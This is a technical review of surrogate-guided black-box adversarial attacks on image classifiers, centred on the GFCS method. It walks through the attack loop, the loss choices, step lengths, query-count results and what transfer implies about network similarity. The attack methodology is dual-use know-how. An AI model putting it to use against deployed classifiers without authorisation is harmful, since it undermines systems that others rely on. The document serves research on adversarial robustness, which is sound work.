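GFCS, a method by Lord and colleagues, also tries surrogate gradients first. They object that SWITCH's fallback estimates a gradient in the full input space, where nearly all directions have no effect on the scores. GFCS instead draws its fallback directions from the surrogate's coimage, and they attribute a "dramatic difference" in results to this choice.

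The objection applies only to SWITCH-RGF, since plain SWITCH never estimates a gradient. How serious it is depends on the image size and the number of classes. The table below compares 50 random directions from the full input space with 50 from the surrogate's coimage, using the error formula of Cheng and colleagues for both. The comparison assumes that directions within each space are equally likely and that the direction in the surrogate's coimage closest to the target's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with it.

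| Images | Input dimensions | Largest possible coimage | Cosine of estimate, full space | Cosine of estimate, coimage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 0.127 | 0.460 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 0.127 | 0.290 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 200 | 0.064 | 0.224 |
| ImageNet at 299 by 299 | 268,203 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.109 |

On these assumptions, the coimage is better in every case, by a factor of two to four on the small images and eight on the largest. The assumed cosine of 0.5 may be too high, because the attacker needs a fallback when the surrogate's gradient has just failed. Still, on TinyImageNet the two fallbacks would break even at a cosine of about 0.14, and a random 200-dimensional subspace would reach about 0.13 by chance.

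SWITCH's query counts partly support the objection. The full-space fallback mostly saved enough queries to make up for those it used on the CIFAR images, but not on TinyImageNet, where the same 50 queries give an estimate only half as accurate. The networks also differ between the data sets, so image size may not fully explain the difference. But the pattern is as expected, and on the full-sized ImageNet pictures that Lord and colleagues mainly used, the fallback should save far fewer queries relative to the number it uses.

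The evidence for the "dramatic difference" itself is weaker. Lord and colleagues did not include SWITCH in their main comparison, and the two papers used different norm bounds and step lengths. Step length alone can have a large effect. When Lord and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 2.0 in SimBA-ODS, the median query count against Inception-v3 fell from 275 to 36, although the source of the directions stayed the same. A fair test would run SWITCH-RGF with each fallback on the same images and change nothing else.

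Ma, Cheng and two co-authors later worked on Prior-OPT, the label-only attack mentioned earlier. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, they criticise previous label-only attacks for setting the surrogate's influence by hand, which works badly when the surrogate's gradient is far from the true one.

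## 2022: trying surrogate gradients one by one, with a random fallback

GFCS ("Gradient First, Coimage Second") is a search method by Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) that tries surrogate gradients one at a time. They adapted its code from the published SimBA-ODS implementation. As in SWITCH, the attacker tests a step in each direction along a surrogate gradient, but can try several surrogates before falling back on directions from the coimage.

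Later work sometimes gives the name incorrectly. For example, *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) expands it as "Greedy-Fool Coordinate Search", perhaps through confusion with GreedyFool, a different attack that needs the target model's own gradients.

### The loop

The attacker starts with an image, one or more surrogates, a step length ε and an l2 bound. A query on the unaltered image gives the starting loss. The attacker then puts all the surrogates in a pool and repeats these steps until the prediction changes or the queries run out:

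1. If the pool still holds a surrogate, draw one at random and take it out. Compute the gradient of its loss at the current image and divide the gradient by its length to get a direction q.
2. If the pool is empty, draw any surrogate at random, draw a weight between −1 and 1 for each class, and use the resulting ODS direction as q.
3. Move the current image by ε along q, project the result into the norm bound and query the target model. If the loss has risen, keep the new image.
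4. Otherwise, do the same with a step of ε in the opposite direction.
5. After any kept step, put all the surrogates back in the pool. If neither step helped, leave the image as it was. Return to step 1.

Removing a surrogate from the pool keeps the attacker from repeating two failed queries at the same image. In the fallback, the attacker can reuse surrogates freely because each new set of random weights gives a new direction. The attacker keeps only steps that raise the loss, so a run of bad luck wastes queries but never undoes earlier progress, unlike in plain SWITCH, where it can.

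Suppose the pool holds surrogates A and B. Both steps along A's gradient fail, and so do both along B's, which uses four queries. The first ODS direction also fails both ways, but the second works on the first try, so finding a step to keep takes seven queries. A and B then go back into the pool. If A's gradient works on the first try at the new image, the next step takes one query.

The attacker keeps no record of which surrogate or which sign worked last time, so a surrogate whose gradient always needs reversing uses two queries a step for the whole attack. The attacker also accepts any gain without checking whether another surrogate would have given a larger one. Keeping a record could probably save some queries, but the attacker would need rules for how long to trust it.

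The attacker projects each image before querying the model, so it never uses a query on an image outside the bound. Lord and colleagues stress this because some evaluations run SimBA, which has no built-in bound, and then count an attack as a failure if its perturbation exceeds the bound. They instead modify such methods to respect the bound during the attack.

### Which two classes the loss compares

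For untargeted attacks, GFCS uses the margin loss, but the two classes in it come from the target model even when the attacker evaluates the loss on a surrogate. With v as the target model and f as whichever network the attacker is evaluating, the definition is

$$L_f(x) = f_{c_t}(x) - f_{c_s}(x), \qquad c_s = \arg\max_c v_c(x), \quad c_t = \arg\max_{c \neq c_s} v_c(x)$$

Here c_s is the target model's top class and c_t is its runner-up. The attacker sets f to the surrogate and differentiates to choose a direction, then sets f to the target model and only compares values to decide whether to keep the step.

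The GFCS attacker uses the target model's scores to choose which class to push the image towards, then takes the gradient from a surrogate. Suppose the target model returns 3.0 for cat, 2.4 for dog and 0.5 for fox, while a surrogate returns 2.0, 0.3 and 1.8 for the same image. On the target model, dog is 0.6 behind cat and fox is 2.5 behind, so the attacker differentiates the surrogate's dog score minus its cat score. Following the surrogate's ranking would push the image towards fox instead. Using the target's ranking needs no extra query, because the attacker already had the scores for the current image when accepting it. It also keeps the gradient useful after the surrogate has started to misclassify the image.

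The surrogate must therefore share at least the two output classes in question with the target. The fallback doesn't require shared classes, since it uses random weights on whatever classes the surrogate has.

The code also needs to keep c_s fixed at the correct class. If the attacker ranks the classes afresh at each candidate image, the loss on the target model is always the second-highest score minus the highest, so it can never exceed zero. A step that took cat to 2.5 and dog to 3.3 would then give −0.8, lower than the starting −0.6, and the attacker would reject a successful adversarial example. With c_s fixed at cat, the same step gives +0.8. Fixing c_s matches the intention of Lord and colleagues, who attack only images that the target model classifies correctly and treat c_s as the true label throughout.

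### A search inside the coimage

The margin gradient is a special case of an ODS direction, so the two parts of the loop differ only in the class weights, which the first part takes from the target model's ranking and the fallback draws at random. With 1,000 classes, random weights typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 with the margin weights, so the fallback is very unlikely to repeat a gradient that has just failed.

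In the fallback, as in coordinate search, the attacker tries one direction at a time, both ways, and keeps any improvement. But a single ODS step can change every pixel in the image rather than just one, in a pattern that affects the surrogate's scores. The attacker also recomputes the surrogate's class-score gradients as the image changes, so the directions don't come from a fixed list as they do in SimBA.

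Using several surrogates widens the choice of directions, since each surrogate has its own coimage. Four ImageNet surrogates could together cover up to 4,000 dimensions, although each draw comes from only one of them.

### A worked example on cosine and dimension

An idealised case shows how much a search inside the coimage saves. Suppose the margin loss starts at −5 and so has to rise by 5. The target model's loss is linear, with a gradient of length 2, and the l2 bound is 12.27, the usual one for a 224 by 224 image. A step of length ε at cosine c to the gradient then raises the loss by 2εc.

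In the first case, the surrogate gradient has a cosine of 0.3 and the step length is 2. Each step raises the loss by 2 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.2. Four steps raise it by 4.8, just short of the required increase, so the attacker needs five. The steps all point the same way, so the perturbation has length 10, which is within the bound. If every step works on the first try, the attack takes six queries, including one on the original image. With a cosine of −0.3, every step would need reversing and the total would be 11.

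For random directions in d dimensions, the squared cosine again averages 1/d. The attacker reverses any step with the wrong sign, so the absolute cosines accumulate. Their mean is about 0.8/√d, because the cosines are nearly normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, and the mean absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation.

If the random steps are at right angles to one another, SimBA's √T·ε rule applies, and the longest steps that fit the bound are 12.27/√T. The total rise in the loss after T steps is the number of steps times the gain from each:

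$$T \times 2 \times \frac{12.27}{\sqrt{T}} \times \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{d}} \approx 19.6\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{d}}$$

This reaches 5 when T is about 0.065d. At an average of 1.5 queries per step, the attack takes roughly one query for every ten dimensions.

| Source of directions | Cosine (mean size) | Step length | Steps kept | Queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Surrogate gradient | 0.3 | 2.0 | 5 | 6 |
| Random, 1,000 dimensions containing the true gradient | 0.025 | 1.5 | 65 | about 100 |
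| Random, all 150,528 dimensions | 0.002 | 0.12 | about 9,800 | about 15,000 |

The 1.5 queries per step are close to what Guo and colleagues measured for SimBA, but a surrogate's coimage would contain only part of the target's gradient. If the coimage direction closest to the true gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with it, each step gains half as much and the attack takes four times as many queries, about 400. That is still nearly 40 times fewer than a search over all pixels.

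The cosine of 0.3 is also high. Liu and colleagues found nearly orthogonal gradients, with an average cosine of about 0.02 between VGG-16 and three ResNets. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports 0.024 between surrogates and separate test models for a standard momentum attack, although the surrogates averaged 0.185 among themselves. Cosines are higher for small images. In *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, eight surrogates had average cosines of 0.11 to 0.24 with one CIFAR-10 target in untargeted attacks and 0.09 to 0.19 in targeted ones.

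In the example, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.02 would fail. If its direction never changed, a perturbation of the full 12.27 would raise the loss by only 0.5, and reaching the required 5 would take a cosine of at least 0.204. But GFCS often succeeds on real networks within a handful of queries, so the linear example must be too pessimistic in some other respect.

One likely reason is that the surrogate gradient turns as the image changes. If each new gradient had a cosine of only 0.05 with the target's but was at right angles to all the earlier ones, 25 steps of length 2 would be enough, and the perturbation would still be only 10 long. Signed averages may also understate the gradients' usefulness. Cosines of +0.1 on half the images and −0.1 on the other half average to zero, but GFCS can use both. Finally, a cosine compares the gradients at a single point, and the two networks'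 outputs may change more similarly over a whole step of length 2. The published averages don't show how much each of these matters. The example's six queries are not a prediction, even though six happens to be the median that Lord and colleagues report for one of their targets.

### When the gradients run out

If the loss is curved, both steps along a surrogate gradient can fail, as in SWITCH. Even if the loss is linear, every surrogate can fail at once when the perturbation has reached the norm bound.

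If the surrogate's cosine in the worked example is 0.15 instead of 0.3 and everything else stays the same, six steps of length 2 raise the loss by 3.6. The projection cuts the seventh step short at a distance of 12.27 from the original image, where the loss has risen by 3.68 to −1.32. Another step forward along the same gradient goes outside the bound, and the projection brings it back to the same image. A step in reverse lowers the loss. With no other surrogate to try, the attacker has to find a different direction.

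A new direction now has to raise the loss by more than the projection lowers it. If the direction is at right angles to the existing perturbation, adding a step of length 2 makes the perturbation 12.43 long, and the projection shrinks everything by about 1.3% to fit. This removes about 0.05 of the earlier gain, so the new direction helps only if its cosine with the target's gradient is above about 0.012. About 70% of random directions from the 1,000 dimensions containing the gradient pass this test when either added or subtracted, compared with only a few in a million from all 150,528 dimensions. An attacker searching the whole space would need far shorter steps to make any progress.

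It is less clear whether SimBA-style trial and error is the best way to search the coimage. Lord and colleagues chose it for simplicity and accept a small number of failures. They expect ODS-RGF, which averages measured slopes along many ODS directions, to reduce the failures. The linear example gives this some support. By the error formula of Cheng and colleagues, slopes along 44 random directions in the 1,000 dimensions give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.205, and a single step along it to the bound would complete the attack. This would take about 46 queries instead of 100, because the attacker uses the size of each change and not only its sign.

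But the fallback usually only has to move the image to a place where a surrogate gradient works again, and one lucky ODS step can do this with one query. An averaged estimate uses all its queries before the attacker moves the image. A reasonable compromise would be to start with single tries and switch to averaging after several fail, though this adds another setting to choose.

### Step length

Lord and colleagues tuned only the step length. They tried a small range of values on images separate from the 2,000 test images, attacking VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and chose 2.0 for all three targets. A separate value for each target would have worked better. They could also have reduced the query counts by giving up about 1% of the successes.

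A step of 2.0 is ten times the SimBA-ODS default, which Tashiro and colleagues took from SimBA. But it is not unusual for gradient attacks. Cheng and colleagues also used 2 for P-RGF, with the same bound. SimBA needs short steps because a random direction uses up perturbation length for very little gain, while a long step is worthwhile along a good surrogate gradient. With steps of 0.2, the surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.3 in the worked example would need 42 steps, or 43 queries instead of six.

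Long steps leave less room for correction. For a 224 by 224 image, the bound is 12.27, so six steps of length 2 in a straight line, or about 37 at right angles to one another, nearly reach it. Curvature also matters more over a long step, so both directions fail more often. The fallback makes long steps less risky because a failed gradient no longer ends the attack.

The same step length may not suit other bounds. Lord and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images, for which their formula gives a bound of about 1.75. They state that they kept the step length fixed in all their experiments, so a single step there would be longer than the bound. The first step would end on the bound's edge, and later steps could only move around that edge or back inside. Every method they compared solved this easy problem completely, but on a harder one it would be sensible to scale the step with the bound.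 Keeping the same ratio as for the 224 by 224 images would give a step of about 0.29.

### The pool and the size of the images

The loop works with any number of surrogates. Lord and colleagues used either ResNet-152 alone or a pool of four: VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2. Each try needs the gradient of only one surrogate, so a larger pool doesn't slow down a step that succeeds on the first try. Attacking the average loss of four surrogates would require all four gradients for each try.

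A larger pool gives the attacker more gradients to try before falling back on random weights, but it wastes more queries when all the gradients keep failing. At each new image, the attacker uses two queries to find this out with one surrogate and eight with four. It uses them again after every successful fallback step, because the pool is full again. If the fallback then needs 1.5 queries to make progress, a step takes 3.5 queries with one surrogate and 9.5 with four. Four surrogates are worth using if such failures are rare or if the extra gradients often work when the first one fails.

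Comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of pool size, because ResNet-152 is not among the four. The larger set also contains close relatives of two targets, with VGG-19 related to VGG-16 and ResNet-34 to ResNet-50. A gain from using the larger set could come from having more surrogates or from one being especially similar to the target.

Image size matters when the networks expect different inputs. Inception-v3 takes 299 by 299 pixel images, while the surrogates normally take 224 by 224. Many networks average their last feature maps down to a fixed size, so a surrogate will accept the larger image without an error. But objects then appear about a third larger than in the images the surrogate normally processes, and its learned features no longer match them. Lord and colleagues found this mistake in the code for some competing attacks.

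Their remedy is to treat resizing as the surrogate's first layer. Bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours, is a linear operation. If the matrix B shrinks the image x to Bx, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the large image:

$$\nabla_x L_s(Bx) = B^\top\, \nabla L_s(Bx)$$

The attacker thus gets a direction with 268,203 coordinates directly and divides it by its length only after this conversion, so a step of 2.0 has length 2.0 on the target's image. Lord and colleagues gave the competing methods the same correction. Otherwise, some of GFCS's advantage on Inception-v3 would have come from properly sized inputs.

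### The loss for targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Lord and colleagues replace the margin loss with log p_t, where p_t is the softmax probability of the target class t. This rewards steps that raise the target class's score relative to all other classes, not just the strongest one.

The earlier near-tie shows the difference. The target class, fox, has a score of 1.0, and cat and dog both have 2.7. Suppose a step raises fox by 0.05 and cat by 0.1 and lowers dog by 0.1. The targeted margin loss falls with either this step or its reverse, so an attacker using that loss would reject both. The forward step raises the log-probability of fox from −2.48 to −2.44, so an attacker using log-probability would keep it.

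The gradient of the log-probability is again a weighted sum of class-score gradients, so it also lies in the surrogate's coimage. The weight is 1 − p_t on the target class and −p_c on every other class c. If the target is fox and a surrogate gives cat 61%, dog 34% and fox 5%, the weights are +0.95 on fox, −0.61 on cat and −0.34 on dog.

These probabilities come from the surrogate, not the target model. In an untargeted attack, the target model's ranking determines which two classes the surrogate gradient compares. In a targeted attack, the attacker supplies the target class, but the surrogate's probabilities determine how much the gradient pushes down each of the others. If the surrogate favours cat while the target model favours dog, the gradient mostly pushes down cat when it should push down dog. The target model's scores affect a targeted attack only when the attacker decides whether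 to keep the step.

The surrogate may also predict fox with near certainty before the target model does. All the weights are then close to zero, so steps along the raw gradient would barely change the image. Dividing by the gradient's length restores the full step, but the direction then depends on how the surrogate splits the remaining fraction of a percent of probability among the other classes. That split may have little to do with which classes still score above fox on the target model.

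## 2022: the one-by-one search against prior-guided estimators

Lord and colleagues compared GFCS with SimBA-ODS, P-RGF, ODS-RGF, SimBA++ and LeBA in untargeted attacks on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. For each target model, they chose 2,000 ImageNet images that the model classifies correctly, about twice the usual number. Every method attacked the same images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image and an l2 bound of √(0.001·D), where D is the input dimension. This bound is 12.27 for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and 16.37 for Inception-v3, which takes larger images.

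Most methods ran twice, once with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate and once with the pool of four other networks. LeBA, which works with only one surrogate, first retrained ResNet-152 on 1,000 separate images and then attacked the test images with the weights fixed. Nobody had published code for ODS-RGF, so Lord and colleagues wrote their own version.

The table gives the median number of queries, with the success rate in brackets. The first three columns are for ResNet-152 alone.

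| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, four surrogates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SimBA-ODS, step 0.2 (default) | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) | 227 (96.65%) |
| SimBA-ODS, step 2.0 | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) | 29 (100%) |
| P-RGF, default settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) | 232 (99.15%) |
| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's settings | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) | 60 (99.60%) |
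| ODS-RGF | 44 (99.95%) | 33 (100%) | 77 (99.95%) | 77 (100%) |
| SimBA++ | 30 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 59 (99.40%) | – |
| LeBA | 8 (100%) | – | 27 (99.45%) | – |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) | 9 (99.40%) |

GFCS has the lowest median in every column, though not always by much. On ResNet-50, it is practically tied with SimBA++, at 4 ± 0.4 against 5 ± 0.5 (median ± standard error). Its leads over LeBA are clearer, at 6 ± 0.3 against 8 ± 0.7 on VGG-16 and 18 ± 1.1 against 27 ± 3.1 on Inception-v3. LeBA has no ResNet-50 figure because its code crashed before finishing the images.

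LeBA's medians also leave out the queries it used for retraining. As Yang and colleagues point out, LeBA with fixed weights is the same attack as SimBA++ except for the retrained surrogate. Retraining therefore explains the drop from 30 queries to 8 on VGG-16. In Yang and colleagues' tests, LeBA took a mean of 145.5 queries per image against VGG-16 while it was still learning. At that rate, 1,000 training images would take about 145,000 queries, or 73 for each of the 2,000 test images. An attacker with many more images would use fewer training queries per image, but GFCS needs no preparation.

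### The images that GFCS misses

With one surrogate, GFCS failed on 28 of the 2,000 Inception-v3 images, LeBA on 11, and ODS-RGF on one. GFCS failed on two images on VGG-16 and three on ResNet-50, while SimBA++ failed on none on either network.

The median doesn't reflect the queries used in these failures. If the attacker runs every failed attack to the limit, GFCS's 28 failures use 280,000 queries, or 140 per image averaged over all 2,000 images. ODS-RGF's one failure adds 5 per image. An attacker who needs nearly every image might therefore prefer ODS-RGF on Inception-v3, even though its median is four times as high. If only some of the images are needed, the attacker can save queries by using GFCS and dropping the difficult ones early. The attacker could also start with GFCS and switch to ODS-RGF after a few hundred queries.

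Lord and colleagues say that GFCS inherits its failures from SimBA-ODS, which it uses as a fallback. The results with one surrogate fit this explanation, since SimBA-ODS with the same step length failed on 30 Inception-v3 images. But it doesn't explain why GFCS failed on 12 images with four surrogates, when SimBA-ODS succeeded on all 2,000.

One possible reason is that the GFCS attacker keeps trying gradients that no longer work, which leaves fewer queries for the fallback. Another is that the first long steps along the loss gradients move the image to the edge of the norm bound in a direction that is hard to correct. Lord and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but an attacker could easily check the first by skipping the surrogate gradients for a while after they fail several times in a row.

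### How much the settings explain

When Lord and colleagues gave SimBA-ODS the step length of 2.0 they had chosen for GFCS, its median query count on VGG-16 fell from 117 to 15. With both methods at 2.0, the main remaining difference is that GFCS tries the gradient of the attack loss before any random class weights, so the effect of that choice can be separated from the effect of step length.

| Target model and surrogates | Reduction from the longer step | Further reduction from trying loss gradients first |
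|---|---:|---:|
| VGG-16, one surrogate | 7.8 times | 2.5 times |
| ResNet-50, one surrogate | 8.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Inception-v3, one surrogate | 7.6 times | 2.0 times |
| Inception-v3, four surrogates | 7.8 times | 3.2 times |

Most of the improvement over the published SimBA-ODS comes from changing one number. Trying the loss gradient first still cuts the median by at least half and adds almost no complexity.

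P-RGF also improved with different settings. By default, it samples 50 random directions for each estimate and takes steps of length 2. With ODS-RGF's settings of 10 directions and steps of length 0.5, the median fell from 128 to 48 on VGG-16 and from 62 to 16 on ResNet-50.

Each estimate requires fewer queries when P-RGF samples fewer directions, but P-RGF also relies more on the surrogate. For a 224 by 224 image, the cosine above which the attacker should follow the surrogate gradient alone falls from about 0.026 with 50 directions to 0.011 with 10. P-RGF therefore switches to the unmixed surrogate gradient much sooner with the smaller sample and behaves more like GFCS. It still can't match GFCS's lowest medians, because the attacker uses ten queries to measure the length of the true gradient before taking the first step, and the median GFCS attack on VGG-16 or ResNet-50 has already finished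 by then.

Lord and colleagues conclude that most of ODS-RGF's published advantage over P-RGF came from its default settings. Their median query counts support this, since P-RGF with the same settings comes close to ODS-RGF on VGG-16 and beats it on ResNet-50. But Tashiro and colleagues list the same sample size and step length for both methods in their original comparison, where ODS-RGF still took over a third fewer queries on average, so different defaults can't explain that gap. Tashiro and colleagues used another surrogate, ResNet-34, and reported means instead of medians. Perhaps P-RGF needs very few queries when the surrogate gradient works and many when it doesn't, which would give it a low median and a high mean.

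ODS-RGF might also have improved with different settings. Its medians of 33, 44 and 77 are all multiples of 11, which is consistent with each step using ten queries to measure slopes and one to evaluate the new image. If so, the median attack took only three steps on ResNet-50, four on VGG-16 and seven on Inception-v3. Three steps of 0.5 can move the image by at most 1.5, about an eighth of the bound. In Tashiro and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, the median perturbation was also 1.50 long. If one step of 2.0 could replace four steps of 0.5, the median on VGG-16 would fall from 44 to about 11. GFCS would still need fewer queries, but the gap would be much smaller.

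Lord and colleagues say they reported any setting they found to work better than a method's default. Their results include such settings for only two of the five methods they compared with GFCS, SimBA-ODS and P-RGF. The other three ran with their defaults, and it is unclear how thoroughly Lord and colleagues searched for better settings for them. Yang and colleagues had noted that SimBA++, for example, might improve with a different number of transfer steps or interval between transfers.

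The results suggest that an attacker doesn't need an elaborate estimator to get a low median. With its longer step, even SimBA-ODS, which is no more complicated than GFCS, had a lower median than either version of P-RGF in all four columns. But the results don't show that simplicity itself is an advantage, because LeBA, one of GFCS's two closest rivals, is the most elaborate method in the comparison. GFCS, LeBA and the other close rival, SimBA++, all take full steps along surrogate gradients. Lord and colleagues also emphasise following the surrogate when they write that earlier methods pursued transfer "too timidly".

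### Removing the fallback

Lord and colleagues also ran GFCS with only the loss gradients. This version gets stuck once every surrogate gradient fails in both directions, so its success rate is the share of images it can attack successfully without the fallback.

| Target model | Gradients only, one surrogate | Full GFCS, one surrogate | Gradients only, four surrogates | Full GFCS, four surrogates |
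|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16 | 58.55% | 99.90% | 98.65% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.90% | 99.85% | 96.50% | 99.95% |
| Inception-v3 | 38.25% | 98.60% | 80.20% | 99.40% |

With one surrogate, the gradients alone failed on 829 of the 2,000 VGG-16 images and on most of the Inception-v3 images (1,235). This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the attack "seldom" runs out of useful gradients. The statement is reasonable for four surrogates on VGG-16 or ResNet-50, where fewer than 4% of images needed the fallback.

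The median query count barely reflects the fallback's importance. On VGG-16, the reduced attack and full GFCS both have a median of 6 queries, even though the reduced attack fails on two images in five. The median depends only on the easier half of the images, and the surrogate gradient is enough for those.

Lord and colleagues also counted how many queries each successful attack used on loss gradients and how many on fallback directions. In the scatter plots, a dense band of images needed 1 to 10 queries in total and little or no fallback. Images outside this band typically needed about ten times as many fallback queries as gradient queries. Far fewer images were this difficult with four surrogates.

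That ratio roughly shows how hard the search becomes once the gradients fail. With one surrogate, the attacker uses at least two gradient queries between successful fallback steps. At ten fallback queries for every gradient query, a successful fallback step takes about 20 queries, or ten random directions each tried with both signs. If the loss were linear and the image well inside the norm bound, nearly every direction would help with one sign or the other. That so few steps succeed suggests that curvature or the bound is blocking most of them.

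It also means that gradients can solve most images while the fallback uses most of the queries. Suppose 90 images take 6 gradient queries each, and ten take 20 gradient queries and 200 fallback queries each. The gradients alone solve 90% of the images, but the fallback accounts for 2,000 of the 2,740 queries. Improving the fallback could therefore reduce the total far more than improving the gradient steps on the easy images, which could save at most 540 queries.

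### A fixed list of directions

SimBA already does well with the same list of directions for every image, so a better list might make surrogates unnecessary during the attack. There was some reason to expect this because researchers had found universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. These patterns suggest that some of a network's weaknesses extend across the whole image space.

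Lord and colleagues tested the idea with a variant called SimBA-PCA. They computed gradients of randomly chosen class scores for a sample of images and made them the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gave a list of orthogonal directions, starting with those that best reproduce the gradients as a whole. The attacker goes through this list as in SimBA.

SimBA-PCA needed far fewer queries than SimBA with single pixels. It also beat directions computed in the same way from the photographs, so the gradients contain more than the most common patterns in the pictures. But it was no better overall than the low-frequency patterns of the discrete cosine transform, which require no network, and it was sometimes slightly worse. GFCS was much more efficient than all of them.

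A fixed list can capture which patterns tend to matter on average. For each image, the attacker still needs queries to find out whether to add or subtract each pattern, and the step length is the same however much the pattern matters. A surrogate gradient computed at the image estimates all the signs and relative sizes at once. If the true gradient is spread over 100 directions in the list, SimBA has to test them one by one, while testing the surrogate's estimate of the whole combination takes one or two queries.

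SimBA-PCA and GFCS both use gradients from networks the attacker owns. They differ mainly in that GFCS recomputes the gradients at each new image. This supports Lord and colleagues' view that the local information matters most, although the experiment covers only methods that try one direction at a time. A gradient estimator could make better use of a fixed list, because it measures how much each direction matters instead of only whether it helps.

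### Targeted attacks and tighter bounds

For targeted attacks, Lord and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, randomly chosen target classes and the pool of four surrogates. GFCS again needed far fewer queries than SimBA-ODS. This time, though, it needed the fallback at least once on more than half of the images, so loss gradients alone would have failed on most images. They were still enough for a large minority, and they account for the lead over SimBA-ODS, which has the same fallback but doesn't try the loss gradients first.

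SimBA-ODS was the only competing method in this test. The published P-RGF code supports only untargeted attacks, as did the version of ODS-RGF that Lord and colleagues built from it. Yang and colleagues had published no targeted results or code for LeBA. TREMBA has strong targeted results, but its design depends on the l-infinity norm.

SimBA-ODS may also be a weak baseline for targeted attacks. With four surrogates and an l2 bound of 5, Tashiro and colleagues found that SimBA-ODS took a mean of 2,843 queries and succeeded on 90.3% of images, while ODS-RGF took 1,285 and succeeded on 99.0%. Some of this gap may arise because they ran SimBA-ODS without the bound, counted only perturbations shorter than 5 as successes, and used the short default step. Even so, a large lead over SimBA-ODS doesn't establish that GFCS beats the best gradient estimators at targeted attacks.

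Lord and colleagues also repeated the untargeted attacks on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with a bound of 5, less than half the usual 12.27. With steps of 2.0, an attacker moving in a straight line reaches this bound halfway through the third step. GFCS still succeeded on more images than the other methods at low query counts, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on a generous bound. With one surrogate, though, its success rate levelled off slightly below that of some competitors, including ODS-RGF. A tight bound leaves less room to recover from early steps in a poor direction.

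The CIFAR-10 test was much easier. The target was ResNet-110 and the surrogate was ResNet-20, a much shallower network of the same design. Every method found an adversarial example for every image, usually within a few hundred queries, and GFCS was again the fastest. Because the two networks are so similar, the test gives little evidence of how well GFCS works with less closely related surrogates.

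### Have the networks learned similar functions?

Lord and colleagues present the attack partly as a way to study networks. They assume that separately trained networks learn similar functions, and they take the attack's low query counts and failure rates as confirmation. In their conclusion, they say more carefully that the networks are similar in the sense that the algorithm relies on.

The low failure rate is weak evidence for this. In Tashiro and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-50, plain RGF succeeded on all 300 images under the same l2 bound without any surrogate. With enough queries, an attacker can find adversarial examples for nearly every image, however little the surrogate has in common with the target model. The low query counts and the success of the gradients without the fallback are stronger evidence, because neither would be possible if the surrogate gradient were no better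 than a random direction.

A surrogate's gradient can be far better than random and still very different from the target's. If the cosine between the two is 0.05, for example, the surrogate's gradient accounts for only 0.25% (0.05²) of the squared length of the target's. GFCS can even use a surrogate whose gradient points the wrong way on half of the images. Few people would say that two such networks had learned the same function. The attack needs only a little shared sensitivity and queries to filter out the steps that don't work.

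The choice of networks also makes agreement more likely. All three target models and all five surrogates are convolutional networks, which detect local patterns with small filters applied across the whole image. All were trained on the same ImageNet photographs and labels, and several are close relatives, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the attack succeeded using only the gradients on 75.90% of images for ResNet-50, 58.55% for VGG-16 and 38.25% for Inception-v3. This fits the idea that related designs learn more similar functions. However, similarity doesn't explain all of the difference, because Inception-v3 is also harder to attack without a surrogate. Plain RGF needed about twice as many queries for it as for ResNet-50.

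ResNet-152 alone was also a better source of directions for attacking ResNet-50 than the pool of four networks. When the pool replaced ResNet-152, the median rose from 33 queries to 44 for ODS-RGF and from 11 to 14 for SimBA-ODS with long steps. On Inception-v3, the same change left the ODS-RGF median unchanged and lowered the median for SimBA-ODS with long steps from 36 to 29. The choice of surrogate would matter much less if all of these networks had learned practically the same function.

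In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) also take transfer as evidence about a network's function, but they treat similarity as a matter of degree and do not conclude that networks in general are alike. They measured how similar 69 ImageNet classifiers were by how well attacks transferred between them. They also found that ensembles benefit from combining networks with different kinds of components, which would make little sense if all the networks made the same mistakes.

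Shared training data is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Tashiro and colleagues' label-only attack kept most of the benefit of ODS when they trained the surrogates on other ImageNet classes. Those surrogates still learned from ordinary photographs in the same collection, so the result doesn't show what would happen with medical scans or drawings. GFCS could use surrogates trained on other classes only in its fallback.

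Lord and colleagues also describe networks with the same vulnerabilities as having learned similar features. This is a stronger claim than saying they share vulnerabilities, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways. Suppose one network computes two internal numbers, a and b, and returns the score 3a − 4b. Another stores b first and a second, and returns −4 times its first number plus 3 times its second. The two scores are identical for every image, so any change to the image affects them equally. But adding 0.1 directly to the first stored number raises the first network's score by 0.3 and lowers the second network's score by 0.4.

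*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) develops this point with a mathematical model in which an attack on the input transfers perfectly between networks that compute the same function, while an attack on their internal representations is very unlikely to transfer. Its tests on image classifiers show the same pattern. GFCS changes only the input image, so its success can be evidence about how the networks respond to images, but not about whether they represent images in the same way.

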